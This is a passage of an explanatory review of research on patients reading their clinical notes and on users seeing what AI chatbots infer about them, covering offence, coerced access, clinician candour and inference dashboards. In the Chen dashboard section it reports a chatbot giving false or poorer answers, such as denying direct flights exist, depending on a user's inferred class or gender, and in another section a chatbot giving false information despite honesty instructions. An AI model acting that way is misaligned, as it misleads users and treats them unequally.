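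Earlier studies had reported much less offence. Fagerlund and colleagues cite one in which seven of 85 readers of psychotherapy notes (8%) had felt offended, and a pilot in which 9% had. But clinicians had decided which patients could take part in the pilot, whereas the four-country survey was open to anyone who used the portal, including people who had been through emergency or inpatient psychiatric care. The most favourable results also come from small studies of therapy patients. *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records* (2021) describes one in which 94% of 115 participants thought that reading therapy notes online was a good idea.

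People with a grievance may be keener to answer the survey, and the researchers could not check whether respondents resembled other patients. Estonia, where mental health patients can read only a summary of their care, had the lowest share of respondents who had felt offended, at 18%. Showing patients less may not be the reason, because the Estonian survey was posted outside the record and some people may have answered without having read theirs. Also, 26% of Estonian respondents had had a very negative experience, about the same as in Norway, where patients can read much more.

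*Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records* (Simola, Kujala and colleagues, 2026) examines what offends people, using the answers from Finland. Its respondents partly overlap with those behind the four-country result, so it helps to explain that result but does not confirm it. Among patients in mental health care, 25% had felt offended, compared with 12% of those treated for other conditions and 10% of cancer patients. Differences in age and general health explain some of the gap, but mental health patients were still clearly more likely to be offended after the researchers adjusted for these. Only 0.37% of portal users responded, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

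When 502 people explained what had offended them, a quarter named an error and 17% named a disrespectful tone. Another 12% objected to information they thought unnecessary, such as a note that a patient and spouse no longer had sex. Only 8% objected to a clinician's opinions or conclusions, including 13% of mental health patients and 6% of the others. In one case, a nurse wrote that a cancer patient had cried during care "until patient was blue in the face", and the chief doctor had the line removed at the patient's request.

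Hiding inferences and showing patients only observations would therefore prevent only a small part of the offence. Clinicians can record weight, drinking and old diagnoses accurately, but these entries still offended people. One person in mental health care asked why a psychiatric diagnosis appears in the notes "even if I'm just asking for a plaster on my knee". The diagnosis may have been correct, but the patient objected to seeing it in the notes for an unrelated visit. That objection is close to what contextual integrity, the theory of privacy described earlier, would predict.

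Inferences in psychiatric notes can distress patients. *Open Notes in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, found that trust rose when notes were accurate, respectful and consistent with the session. A minority of patients felt worried, judged or confused, especially when they read an unexplained hypothesis or statement about risk. A clinician who considers a personality disorder unlikely may write "rule out personality disorder" to be thorough, but the patient may read it as a diagnosis.

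### When someone else demands to see the record

Many patients share their records willingly, but sharing can still worry them. In the 2017 American survey 38% had shown or discussed a note with someone else, and in the Leeds trial 27 of the 39 who answered had done so, mostly with a partner or relative. *Experiences of Older Mental Health Patients and Their Care Partners* (2025) interviewed ten older patients in psychiatric care and ten relatives or friends who could read their notes through their own accounts. Some of the relatives were relieved to know more, but four of the ten patients worried that reading would distress the person helping them.

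Forced sharing is harder to study. Fagerlund and colleagues asked mental health patients whether family, friends or anyone else had ever demanded access to their records, and 3.1% (188 people) said yes. The rate was highest in Finland, at 5.6%. In addition, 10.7% said someone had seen their health records against their wishes, and 24% did not know whether this had happened.

The 10.7% could include cases as different as a husband reading over his wife's shoulder and an unfamiliar name in the log of staff who had opened the record. Fagerlund and colleagues think a recent hacking incident may explain why the figure was highest in Finland. The 3.1% is closer to a measure of coercion, but it does not show who made the demand, whether the patient gave in, or what happened afterwards, so a demand from a worried mother would count the same as one from a violent partner.

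The true share of patients under pressure could well be higher than 3.1%, because the researchers recruited respondents through the portal. A woman whose husband reads her record may have him beside her when she logs in, and one who has stopped using the portal because her husband knows the password would never see the survey. But the figure could also be too high, since people who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Even if 3% is roughly right, that is many people when a whole country has access, and the harm to some of them could be far worse than taking offence at a note.

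### Why surveys look better than trials

In the Leeds trial, patients' own reports suggested a benefit that the comparison with a control group did not. At the end, nine of the 40 patients with access who answered said that reading their consultations had made them feel much better about their clinicians, and none felt much worse. But over the six months, the score for dealing with clinicians rose by three points both in patients with access and in the control group, who had read nothing. Something other than the record, perhaps the attention that comes with joining a study, was enough to produce that rise.

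In surveys, patients judge how reading their notes affected them, but they cannot know how they would have felt if they hadn't read them. Surveys also tend to leave out people who disliked the idea. The 2017 survey counted as readers only patients who had a portal account and a recent visit, had opened a note, and answered the questionnaire. Someone who felt insulted by a note and then stayed away from the clinic for more than a year would not have been invited.

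Trials, by contrast, can underestimate the effect of reading the record because they count everyone who was offered access, including people who never use it. In Denver, only about a quarter of the patients with access used the website in a typical month after the first three months. Satisfaction there also started at around 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

People answering surveys may credit the record with changes that would have happened anyway. Trials avoid this problem, so their finding of little or no average effect on trust deserves more weight than the enthusiasm in the surveys. But the trials are a poor guide to rare harms. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a harm does not occur among a certain number of people, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. In Leeds, 33 people said they had logged in, so even if none of them had suffered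 serious harm from reading, the true rate could still have been as high as about 9%.

Neither review includes a trial in psychiatric care, so few of the patients most likely to take offence have been studied in randomised trials. A trial there would need to recruit people whom clinicians consider fragile, and some of those at greatest risk, such as people with a controlling partner, might not be able to take part safely. Surveys do reach mental health patients, but they cannot show how many would have lost trust in their clinicians even if they had not read their records.

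Even a much larger trial like the one in Denver could not detect whether doctors write differently when they know patients may read their notes. All the doctors at the clinic had agreed to share their notes, and they did not know which patients had the password. If a doctor left out a suspicion or softened a phrase because a patient might read it, she would have done so for everyone, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed the change.

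## What happened when people were shown computed profiles and predictions

Researchers have shown people several kinds of computed profiles and predictions: guesses a language model made about them from their chats, a chatbot's running estimate of their age and education, the interests Facebook had assigned to them, their credit scores, and their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. The chatbot studies are recent and small. The work on credit scores and genetic risk is older and includes randomised trials, so it gives stronger evidence of how seeing a prediction affects people.

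### Inferences from people's own chats

The 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues spent about 15 minutes browsing what the Reflective Layer had inferred from their exported chats. Each then rated 12 inferences. Participants picked one that stood out to them in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the total was 215.

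Participants rated 166 of these inferences (77.2%) as accurate. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 3.97 out of 5, and their average ratings afterwards were 4.33 for feeling "interested" and 1.67 for feeling "upset". One participant compared the display to a journal because it brought out patterns that were hard to see in the chat logs. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The average comfort rating may understate how comfortable people would be with a typical inference, since the software chose half of the inferences for their sensitivity.

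Some of the discomfort came from wrong inferences. One participant had pasted in a job description when applying for the job, and the software treated a detail from the description as a fact about the applicant. Another found the wrong name on their profile. A third had asked about something once, and the profile described it as a habit. Some inferences came from questions that someone else had typed into a shared account.

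Other inferences were right but unwanted. One participant felt that an inference linking legal records to gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". Another did not want anyone to learn what was new in some unpublished research.

Participants were much more likely to be uncomfortable with inferences they considered wrong. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they rated inaccurate (about two in three) and 15 of the 166 they rated accurate (about one in 11). Better accuracy would probably remove much of the discomfort, but not the discomfort people feel when an inference about them is correct.

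Participants also saw no point in the system knowing 23 of the accurate inferences. The most common reason, which 12 of the 18 participants gave, was that the inference concerned a part of their lives they did not use ChatGPT for. One person who used it mainly for work thought it did not need to remember anything about family.

People make a similar objection about things they have told a chatbot outright. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which 146 users wanted an AI system to forget something they had shared. These cases involved 15 kinds of information, including some outside the usual legal categories of sensitive data, such as moments of emotional vulnerability. Fifteen people then tried a filter that stopped their chosen categories from being remembered, and found it easier to use and understand than deleting entries afterwards.

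In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for these 23 inferences, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. Someone who expects an intrusive inference usually knows what they said to prompt it, while someone surprised by one is left wondering how the system worked it out, what else it could work out, and who will use the result. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised concerns of this kind. One woman read that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it or regret anything she had typed, but she had not expected the system to infer it from her earlier chats.

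The gap between 1.74 and 4.82 probably exaggerates the effect of surprise and intrusion. Each person gave all their ratings in one sitting, so someone who disliked an inference may have marked it down on every scale.

People would probably be surprised to see what a model infers about them, because they are poor at predicting what it can infer. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people in the United States which of eight private attributes a model could infer from innocuous texts, and they did little better than chance. When they rewrote texts to prevent an inference, they succeeded about 28% of the time.

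Participants cared more about who would use an inference than about anything else Monteiro and colleagues asked them about access. The table gives their average comfort out of 5.

| Who uses the inference, and for what | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
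| Third-party tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return, which was not true of advertisers or outside tools. Even the nine who were most concerned about privacy gave the company an average rating of 3.56. But each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings cannot show whether people would mind an advertiser that used an inference to improve conversations. About half the participants found "third-party tools" too abstract to tell apart from advertisers. One participant found advertisements less intrusive than a chatbot that quietly changed how it talked to them, although changing how it talks is much of what the company would use an inference for.

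Monteiro and colleagues had no control group and measured feelings only after people had seen the inferences, so it is unclear whether the display changed how comfortable participants were with ChatGPT, or whether rereading their old chats would have had the same effect. The inferences came from a research tool, not ChatGPT, and participants saw them in a 90-minute session with a researcher, who collected only what they chose to share. Someone who came across "may be socially isolated" in their ChatGPT settings might be less curious and more upset than the participants were.

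Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot's memory lowered people's opinion of it when they could not see what it remembered, and raised their opinion when they could. This result may not extend to inferences, because stored memory mostly repeats what people have said.

### The Barnum effect

People's ratings of a profile's accuracy are a weak test of the profile. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same profile, presented as their individual results. He had put the text together largely from an astrology book, but on average the students rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5. Psychologists use the term *Barnum effect* for people's acceptance of vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) adds that the effect depends on people's readiness to accept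 praise.

The same effect occurs with predictions that people believe come from AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game, then gave each person made-up predictions about their future as an investor, attributed to AI, astrology and a personality test. In their statistical model, people who received positive predictions rated the validity of the AI prediction at about 5.1 out of 7, and the astrological one 0.66 points lower. Negative predictions lowered the ratings by about 1.2 points. People who thought more analytically were no more sceptical of the AI. A company could therefore raise its users' ratings of their profiles just by making the profiles more positive.

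The Barnum effect is strongest for statements that fit many people. "Feels pressure to work when sick" would seem accurate to many employees, while an inference about somebody's legal records would seem accurate to far fewer. Monteiro and colleagues did not show anyone inferences drawn from another person's chats, so it is unclear how many of the 166 "accurate" inferences would have seemed accurate to a stranger.

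The software they adapted has the same weakness. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), 18 people exported their last 200 emails and judged statements that a model had written about them. They marked 76% as correct. Two simpler versions of the software scored 74% and 73%, partly because a model can score well by sticking to obvious statements, such as that the user knew investing carried risks. Participants also rated the accuracy of the statements as a whole at 6.47 out of 7 on average, although they had just marked about a quarter of those they judged as wrong. People seem to be even more generous when they judge the statements as a whole than when they judge them one by one.

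In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang used a better test. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot called Day for about a month. They then read answers to questions such as what the rich owe society, each written by a model as if it were the participant. The model based one answer on the person's chats, one on a questionnaire they had filled in about their values, one on random values and one on values opposite to their own. Without knowing which was which, participants scored how much each answer sounded like them. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were 77 for the chats, 73 for the questionnaire, 51 for the random values and 35 for the opposite values.

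Text that had nothing to do with the participants still scored 51, partly because they found it agreeable and general, so the 77 is best compared with 51, not with zero. The difference shows that the model had learned something about these people from casual conversation, but only slightly more than it could get from 57 survey questions.

Yun and colleagues also had the model fill in the values questionnaire on each person's behalf. Its score matched the person's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two people who answered at random would match about 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so agreement was better than chance but not close. When participants compared unlabeled charts of the two sets of scores, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Some of the five who preferred the model's had answered badly themselves.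 One had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tended to pick the middle of any scale.

One man's reaction shows a further problem with asking people whether a profile of them is right. He had rated the importance of his country's security to him as 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and its explanation was that he did not really think about it. After reading this, he agreed. He may have learned something about himself, but Yun and colleagues suspect *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. If they are right, a rating given after reading a fluent explanation partly measures how persuasive the explanation was. Asking people to describe themselves first, as Yun and colleagues did, at least shows the change.

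Some displayed scores may not be stable. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three AI models repeatedly score the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the user's state. Only 31 measures met their criteria for repeatability. Inferences about lasting traits may be steadier. They cite a study in which ChatGPT rated the personalities of 226 public figures ten times with almost identical results, although models are trained on far more text about public figures than about a typical caller. Where a measure is unstable, a user who sees that the system rated her as frustrated might have seen a different rating if it had scored the same conversation again.

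### A dashboard for the model's estimate of its user

The Barnum effect matters less when a display shows something people know for certain. Chen and colleagues built their 2024 dashboard around LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is far weaker than today's chatbots. The dashboard shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (roughly, wealth and class).

To read the estimate, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose traits they already knew. They had two language models write 13,900 of them, each with an imaginary user who had been given a particular trait, such as being male. They then ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat with an unfinished sentence added at the end, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal numbers at the last word. In each layer of the model this is a list of 5,120 numbers,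 *x*. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here θ is the list of weights the probe learns from the labelled conversations, and σ is the function that does the conversion. Each possible answer, such as "adolescent" or "older adult", has its own probe, and the dashboard displayed the most likely answer with a percentage. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on imaginary conversations they had not seen in training.

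Chen and colleagues changed the estimate by running the idea in reverse. A probe's weights define a direction, and shifting the model's internal numbers in that direction makes the user look more like, say, an older adult to the rest of the model. When someone pinned an attribute on the dashboard, the software added eight times this direction, *v*, to the numbers in ten of the model's layers for every word of the reply:

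x′ = x + 8v

The best directions for this came from a second set of probes, trained on the model's activations at the end of the user's messages, without the added sentence.

To test the controls, Chen and colleagues put 30 questions per attribute to the chatbot under opposite settings, such as male and female. Another model, GPT-4, matched the answers to the settings correctly 93% to 100% of the time. Some changes were subtle and harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low socioeconomic status, it replied that no direct flights existed. Changing the chatbot's estimate of the user can therefore change its replies, but the test used large changes, so it does not prove that the estimate affects replies as much in ordinary use.

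Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme, once without the dashboard, once with it and once with the controls as well. After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. Displaying "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time. All 19 had degrees and 17 were between 18 and 34, while the dashboard had a single category for ages 18 to 64 and another for college and beyond. Accuracy did rise as conversations went on, but the 78% figure is little evidence of whether the dashboard could tell real people apart.

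The dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%, averaged over all turns) than for men (70.4%). One woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood.

Seeing a wrong inference could still be useful. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female. The error explained the bad advice, and he could change the setting and ask again, whereas an error like this in a medical record would simply need correcting.

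Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her. Another wanted to know why the chatbot had not recommended hiking once it took her for a woman. When a man planning ten days in the Maldives lowered his socioeconomic status in the settings, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. These discoveries reduced trust in the chatbot, while ten participants linked their trust to how accurate the display was. The display gave people reasons to trust the chatbot more in some respects and less in others, which is roughly what a good display should do.

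Most participants wanted to keep seeing the user model, and the average rating for wanting this was 6.11 out of 7. But five called it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One said that correcting the display could be unpleasant, because a poor person would have to mark themselves as poor. Most participants were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology, so they were probably more eager than average to look inside a chatbot.

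A display can also raise trust without giving people much reason for it. *Neural Transparency* describes an experiment in which 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, then saw a profile of the chatbot, not of themselves. It charted how empathetic, honest or flattering the chatbot was likely to be, based on the model's internal numbers. After ten minutes of conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the others. The people who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour and revised their instructions no more often, but they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

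The evidence that seeing the chart increased trust is weak. The group that saw it had reported slightly more trust beforehand, and trust changed by about the same amount in both groups during the study. The difference in trust between the groups was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was the only significant result among ten such comparisons. The chart did contain useful information, since one participant noticed that honesty scored low despite explicit instructions to be honest, and the chatbot then gave false information. But the fact that people like a display is little evidence that they understand it.

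### Advertising profiles

Since long before chatbots, Google and Facebook have let users open a page listing the interests their advertising systems have assigned to them. Monteiro and colleagues, summarising research on these pages, report that users were often surprised by what companies had inferred, and found the profiles useful in some ways and creepy in others. Some users edited their entries after seeing them.

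In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center surveyed 963 American adults who used Facebook and directed them to the page where Facebook listed their interests. Before the survey, 74% had not known that Facebook kept this list. After looking at it, 59% said it described their interests fairly well and 27% said it did not. 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled it.

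The Facebook users Pew surveyed were less comfortable than the ChatGPT users, even though Facebook's categories were mostly about hobbies and shopping, while the Reflective Layer covered psychological traits and relationships. One explanation is that Facebook's list existed to sell advertisements, and the ChatGPT users were also uncomfortable with that use. Another is that the ChatGPT users had volunteered for a study about inferences, whereas Pew's sample was broad and most people in it didn't know the list existed. If a chatbot company showed its inferences to everyone, its users would resemble Pew's sample more than the volunteers.

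### Credit scores

A large field experiment on credit scores measured what people did after seeing their profile, which the advertising survey and most of the chatbot studies did not. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied more than 400,000 people with student loans. The lender emailed a randomly chosen group of them that they could view their credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that predicts how likely someone is to repay. People in this group made fewer late payments, and their scores rose by an average of less than one point.

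The effect per borrower is tiny, but it is averaged over everyone the lender emailed, including those who never looked at their score. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, so the emails may have worked by correcting people who thought they were managing better than they were.

Credit scores are unusually well suited to being shown to people. Borrowers see much the same thing as the lenders who use the scores, and they have a fairly clear way to raise a low one, which is to pay on time. But when a chatbot infers that somebody may have an ongoing health problem, the user can't tell how the chatbot is using that inference, and the only obvious responses are to worry or see a doctor.

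### Genetic risk

The best trials of how people respond to upsetting predictions come from genetics. The REVEAL study, a series of American trials, tested what happens when healthy people learn whether they carry a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, enrolled 162 adults who each had a parent with the disease. They randomly assigned about two-thirds to learn their result and withheld it from the rest.

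Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, carriers of the variant were more distressed about the test than non-carriers. People who were distressed before the test were more likely to be distressed after it.

Genetic counsellors explained the results to these participants in person, and the researchers had excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. The trial shows that healthy volunteers can calmly take in a frightening probability when someone prepares them for it. It is much weaker evidence of how people react when they read a prediction alone on a phone, like the patients who opened a cancer gene report before a counsellor had called.

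People acted on the result even though they stayed calm. In an earlier REVEAL trial, people who learned they carried the variant were nearly six times as likely to have changed their long-term care insurance as those who did not learn their result. This was sensible, and it shows why an insurer would like to see the same prediction.

A prediction can also affect the body of the person who reads it, whether or not it is true. *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on this with a total of 223 people. In one, participants ran on a treadmill until exhausted. In the other, they ate a meal while researchers measured how full they felt and took blood samples. About a week later, the researchers gave each participant a genetic result, randomly chosen to be good or bad news regardless of their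 real genes, and then repeated the test.

People who read that they had a gene for poor exercise capacity gave up sooner on the treadmill than they had before, and their lungs worked less efficiently. People who read that they had a gene protecting them against obesity felt fuller after the same meal and produced about two and a half times as much of a hormone that signals fullness. On some measures, people's beliefs about their genes had a larger effect than the genes themselves.

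Turnwald and colleagues measured these effects within a single session and told participants the truth soon afterwards, so the experiments do not show how long the effects would last. Participants also had good reason to believe a laboratory that had taken a sample of their DNA, and they might give a chatbot's guess less weight. If some of the effect carries over to chatbots, telling the woman with the sick-leave note that she might have a chronic illness could make her feel more tired, which would give her a reason to rate the inference as accurate.

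## How clinicians write when they know patients will read

Clinicians choose what to put in a note, so they may write it differently if they know the patient will read it, whereas a credit score or a gene variant stays the same whoever will see it. Many clinicians predicted that they would write less freely once patients could read their notes, and O'Neill and Nguyen's argument about transparency leads to the same prediction. Researchers have tested this prediction by asking clinicians how their writing has changed and by comparing notes from before and after patients gained access.

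The concern is *candour*, meaning how fully the writer of a record sets down doubts, suspicions and unwelcome judgments. A note can change in tone without losing candour. A doctor who used to write "patient refuses tablets" and now writes "patient prefers not to take tablets" still tells a colleague the same fact. But if the doctor suspects that the patient drinks more than he admits and leaves this out, the content of the note has changed, and whoever treats him next will not know to ask.

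### What clinicians say they changed

The largest American survey of clinicians about open notes took place in 2018 at the three health systems that had piloted them. DesRoches, Leveille and colleagues (2020), in *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, invited 6,064 clinicians and received 1,628 responses. They asked physicians whether they had changed seven aspects of their writing. The most common change, reported by 58%, was to language that a patient might take as criticism. Among primary care doctors, 49% had changed their use of terms such as "noncompliant", "patient refuses" and "patient denies", and 26% had changed how they recorded the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms.

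These answers show that doctors changed what they wrote, but not what they wrote instead. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* (Blease, Torous and Hägglund, 2020) describes the 49% as omitting the terms, which is a reasonable guess. It is harder to guess how the differential diagnosis changed. A doctor might have stopped listing cancer, or might have kept listing it and started explaining why it was unlikely. *Generative Language Models and Open Notes* says the nature of these changes "is not understood".

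*Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* (Leonard, Zackula and Wilcher, 2023) gives clearer evidence about the terms clinicians changed. It reports a survey of staff at a large academic hospital in Kansas in the summer of 2021, a few months after federal rules required the hospital to share notes. Of the 402 attending physicians (fully trained doctors) who answered, 221 said they had changed how they wrote, and 144 had stopped using "noncompliant" and similar terms (65% of those who had changed and 36% of all who answered). In written comments, some clinicians said they now avoided naming specific possible diagnoses so as not to frighten patients. At least some of the doctors who changed their differential diagnoses in the earlier survey had probably done the same.

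In the survey by DesRoches and colleagues, 75% of physicians said that sharing notes with patients had not changed the notes' value to other clinicians, 22% said it had made them less valuable and 3% said more valuable. But these physicians were judging their own notes. Colleagues who rely on the notes might disagree, and they would have no way of noticing a suspicion that was never written down.

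In *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, a survey of psychiatric staff in the southern region of Skåne, 22% of 667 respondents said they were less candid 18 months after patients gained access to their notes. The share was 62% among psychologists and 38% among doctors. The overall figure also includes assistant nurses and medical secretaries.

Before the launch, 40.5% of staff worried that they would become less candid, and about half that share later said they had. But among psychologists, about 60% had worried about this, and a similar share later said it had happened. The comparison is rough because the two surveys offered different answer options and did not reach exactly the same people, but it suggests that psychologists predicted their own behaviour fairly well.

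The highest figure comes from Swedish cancer care, where Blease, Torous and Hägglund cite a university hospital survey in which 67% of respondents reported writing less candidly. This was 43 people, so only about 64 can have answered. *Impact on patient-provider relationship and documentation practices* (Zanaboni, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2022) describes what appears to be the same survey, but reports that staff were "more restrictive" in what they wrote. A doctor can be more restrictive without being less candid, for example by cutting padding.

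*Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research up to mid-2023 and found that between 15% and 52% of clinicians, depending on the study, said they were less candid. Part of this spread must come from clinicians meaning different things by "candid". A psychologist might say she is less candid because she has stopped calling patients "difficult" or because she has stopped recording suspicions of abuse, but only the second change withholds something a colleague needs.

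Clinicians may also misreport what they do. Some will not admit to leaving out relevant information because it is a professional failing, while staff who dislike open notes have a reason to exaggerate the damage. In one study in the review, clinicians adapted their language most just after patients gained access, then gradually moved back towards their old habits, so survey results also depend on when clinicians are asked.

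### Shadow records and other hiding places

A suspicion that a clinician leaves out of the note may still exist elsewhere, most famously in a shadow record, like the separate file that American law lets therapists keep. *Healthcare personnels' experience with patients' online access to electronic health records* (Kristiansen, Johansen and Zanaboni, 2019) surveyed hospital staff in two Norwegian regions. It asked about shadow records only in the north, where earlier research had suggested that staff kept them. Over 8% of psychiatric staff there said they had written off-the-record notes in the past year. The survey also asked whether staff had left relevant information out of the record altogether. Among psychiatric staff, 29% said they had (25% according to the paper's conclusion), compared with 18% in the rest of hospital care.

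This is good evidence that shadow records exist, but weaker evidence that open notes cause them. Kristiansen and colleagues did not ask how many staff had kept private notes before patients could log in, and some therapists surely did. They also counted anyone who had kept them even a few times in a year. Busy staff leave things out for many reasons, which may explain some of the 18% outside psychiatry.

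But when Zanaboni and colleagues interviewed 16 staff at two mental health clinics in the same part of Norway in 2020, none reported keeping a hidden journal. One described a physical folder of everyday notes, tests and documents that nobody had yet scanned, which might count as a shadow record depending on what the everyday notes contained. People may also be more willing to admit in an online form than to an interviewer that they keep secret notes.

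The same staff described several other ways to keep information from patients. One never wrote down the results of intelligence tests. Another had stopped setting out hypotheses at length, since these were "things that you can keep to yourself". Two said a clinician could delay signing a note, which keeps it off the portal until they have had time to talk to the patient. Hardly any used the official function for denying access, which they thought was only for severe cases. They pointed out that Norwegian patients had the right to see their records long before they could read them online, so some of these habits may be older than the portal.

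In Skåne, clinicians have an official template for information that patients cannot see online. Only 6.4% of staff used it, while 22% said they were less candid, so most of what they held back was probably not recorded there. Some of it may have been passed on in conversation, because 11% said that staff had begun to report more to each other by word of mouth. A nurse can warn the colleague who takes over her shift that way, but she can't warn a doctor who sees the patient in another town two years later.

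Some omissions protect the patient. A clinician in the Kansas survey could no longer use a child's chart to record concerns about violence against the mother, because her partner could read it. Whoever treats the child next will lack important information, but the partner will not learn that the mother has confided in anyone. Some suspicions are also not worth keeping, as the patient with the doubtful penicillin allergy found.

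### What the notes themselves show

Comparing actual notes avoids the problems of self-report, but only eight of the 42 studies in the 2025 review analysed notes. The rest relied on what clinicians, patients and others said about the notes.

The eight studies produced conflicting results on the simplest measures, readability and length. Two found that notes became harder to read after patients gained access, and another found that they became easier. Two found that progress notes grew longer, while one found no clear change at first and then a gradual shortening. American notes were also changing in these years because hospitals were adopting new software and templates, and before-and-after comparisons cannot separate those changes from the effect of having patients as readers.

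In one of three studies of cancer doctors' notes, researchers used software that counts categories of words, such as positive and negative emotion, and found no significant change in the character of the notes. Blease, Torous and Hägglund point out that the software does not distinguish whose emotions it is counting. The word "angry" counts the same whether the patient was angry with a brother or the doctor found the patient angry.

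Rahimian, Warner and colleagues (2019), in *Significant and Distinctive n-Grams in Oncology Notes*, analysed 102,135 notes by 36 clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They studied *n-grams*, sequences of words that occur together, such as "no evidence of disease". On average the clinicians' use of n-grams did not change, which is how Blease, Torous and Hägglund report the result. According to the 2025 review, however, "distress" and "concerning for" became less common, and "improving" became more common.

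American doctors often use "concerning for" to introduce a suspicion, as in "a new lump concerning for recurrence". The phrase's decline could mean that doctors had found a gentler way to express the same suspicion, that they had stopped writing some suspicions down, or that their patients were doing better. Counts of phrases can't show which of these happened, so they can't show whether the notes changed in content or only in tone.

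The third study, *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2021), covered 143,888 notes and letters by 60 cancer clinicians at the same hospital, from nearly two years before patients gained access to nearly three years after. The average progress note, which records a follow-up visit, grew by about five sentences, from 6,174 characters to 6,648. The section that sets out the doctor's assessment and plan grew by about two sentences. The text also became easier to read, by about a sixth of a school year.

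A longer assessment is mild evidence against wholesale self-censorship, since doctors record their suspicions in that section and deleting them would shorten it. But a doctor could add two sentences explaining a scan and still leave out two words about what she fears it shows. Notes from first consultations, when a diagnosis is often least certain, did not get longer, and their assessment sections were 95 characters shorter on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Rahimian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measures whether a clinician meant to convey information or to withhold it.

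### The German psychiatric notes

The most detailed analysis of notes comes from psychiatry, where the surveys suggest that candour suffers most. The German study by Meier-Diedrich and colleagues, mentioned earlier for finding less demeaning language, covered 876 notes about 97 patients at three rural outpatient clinics near Berlin. Five psychiatrists, four psychologists and a social worker wrote 453 of the notes before patients could read them and 423 after.

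Two trained raters scored the notes on 16 features of language, arranged in opposing pairs, as 1 (not present), 2 (neutral) or 3 (present). Both scored the same tenth of the notes, checked that they agreed, and then divided the rest. The table gives the average scores before and after, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Feature | Before → after | Opposite feature | Before → after |
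|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 2.47 → 2.73* | Incomprehensible | 1.69 → 1.43* |
| Appreciative | 1.58 → 1.57 | Demeaning | 1.60 → 1.21* |
| Destigmatising | 1.44 → 1.41 | Stigmatising | 1.32 → 1.10* |
| Empowering | 1.61 → 1.72 | Controlling | 1.94 → 1.69* |
| Focused on strengths | 1.52 → 1.80* | Focused on deficits | 2.40 → 2.31 |
| Positive emotion | 1.48 → 1.59* | Negative emotion | 1.96 → 1.86 |
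| Personal | 1.07 → 1.40* | Factual | 2.95 → 2.73* |
| Allows for several views | 1.13 → 1.34* | Gives one authoritative view | 2.74 → 2.57* |

Eleven of the 16 features changed, all in the direction that patients would probably prefer, unless they wanted a strictly factual record. Demeaning, stigmatising and controlling language fell, while appreciative and empowering language stayed about the same. Clinicians kept writing about deficits. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues suggest that this is partly because German clinics have to document a patient's problems to justify payment for treatment.

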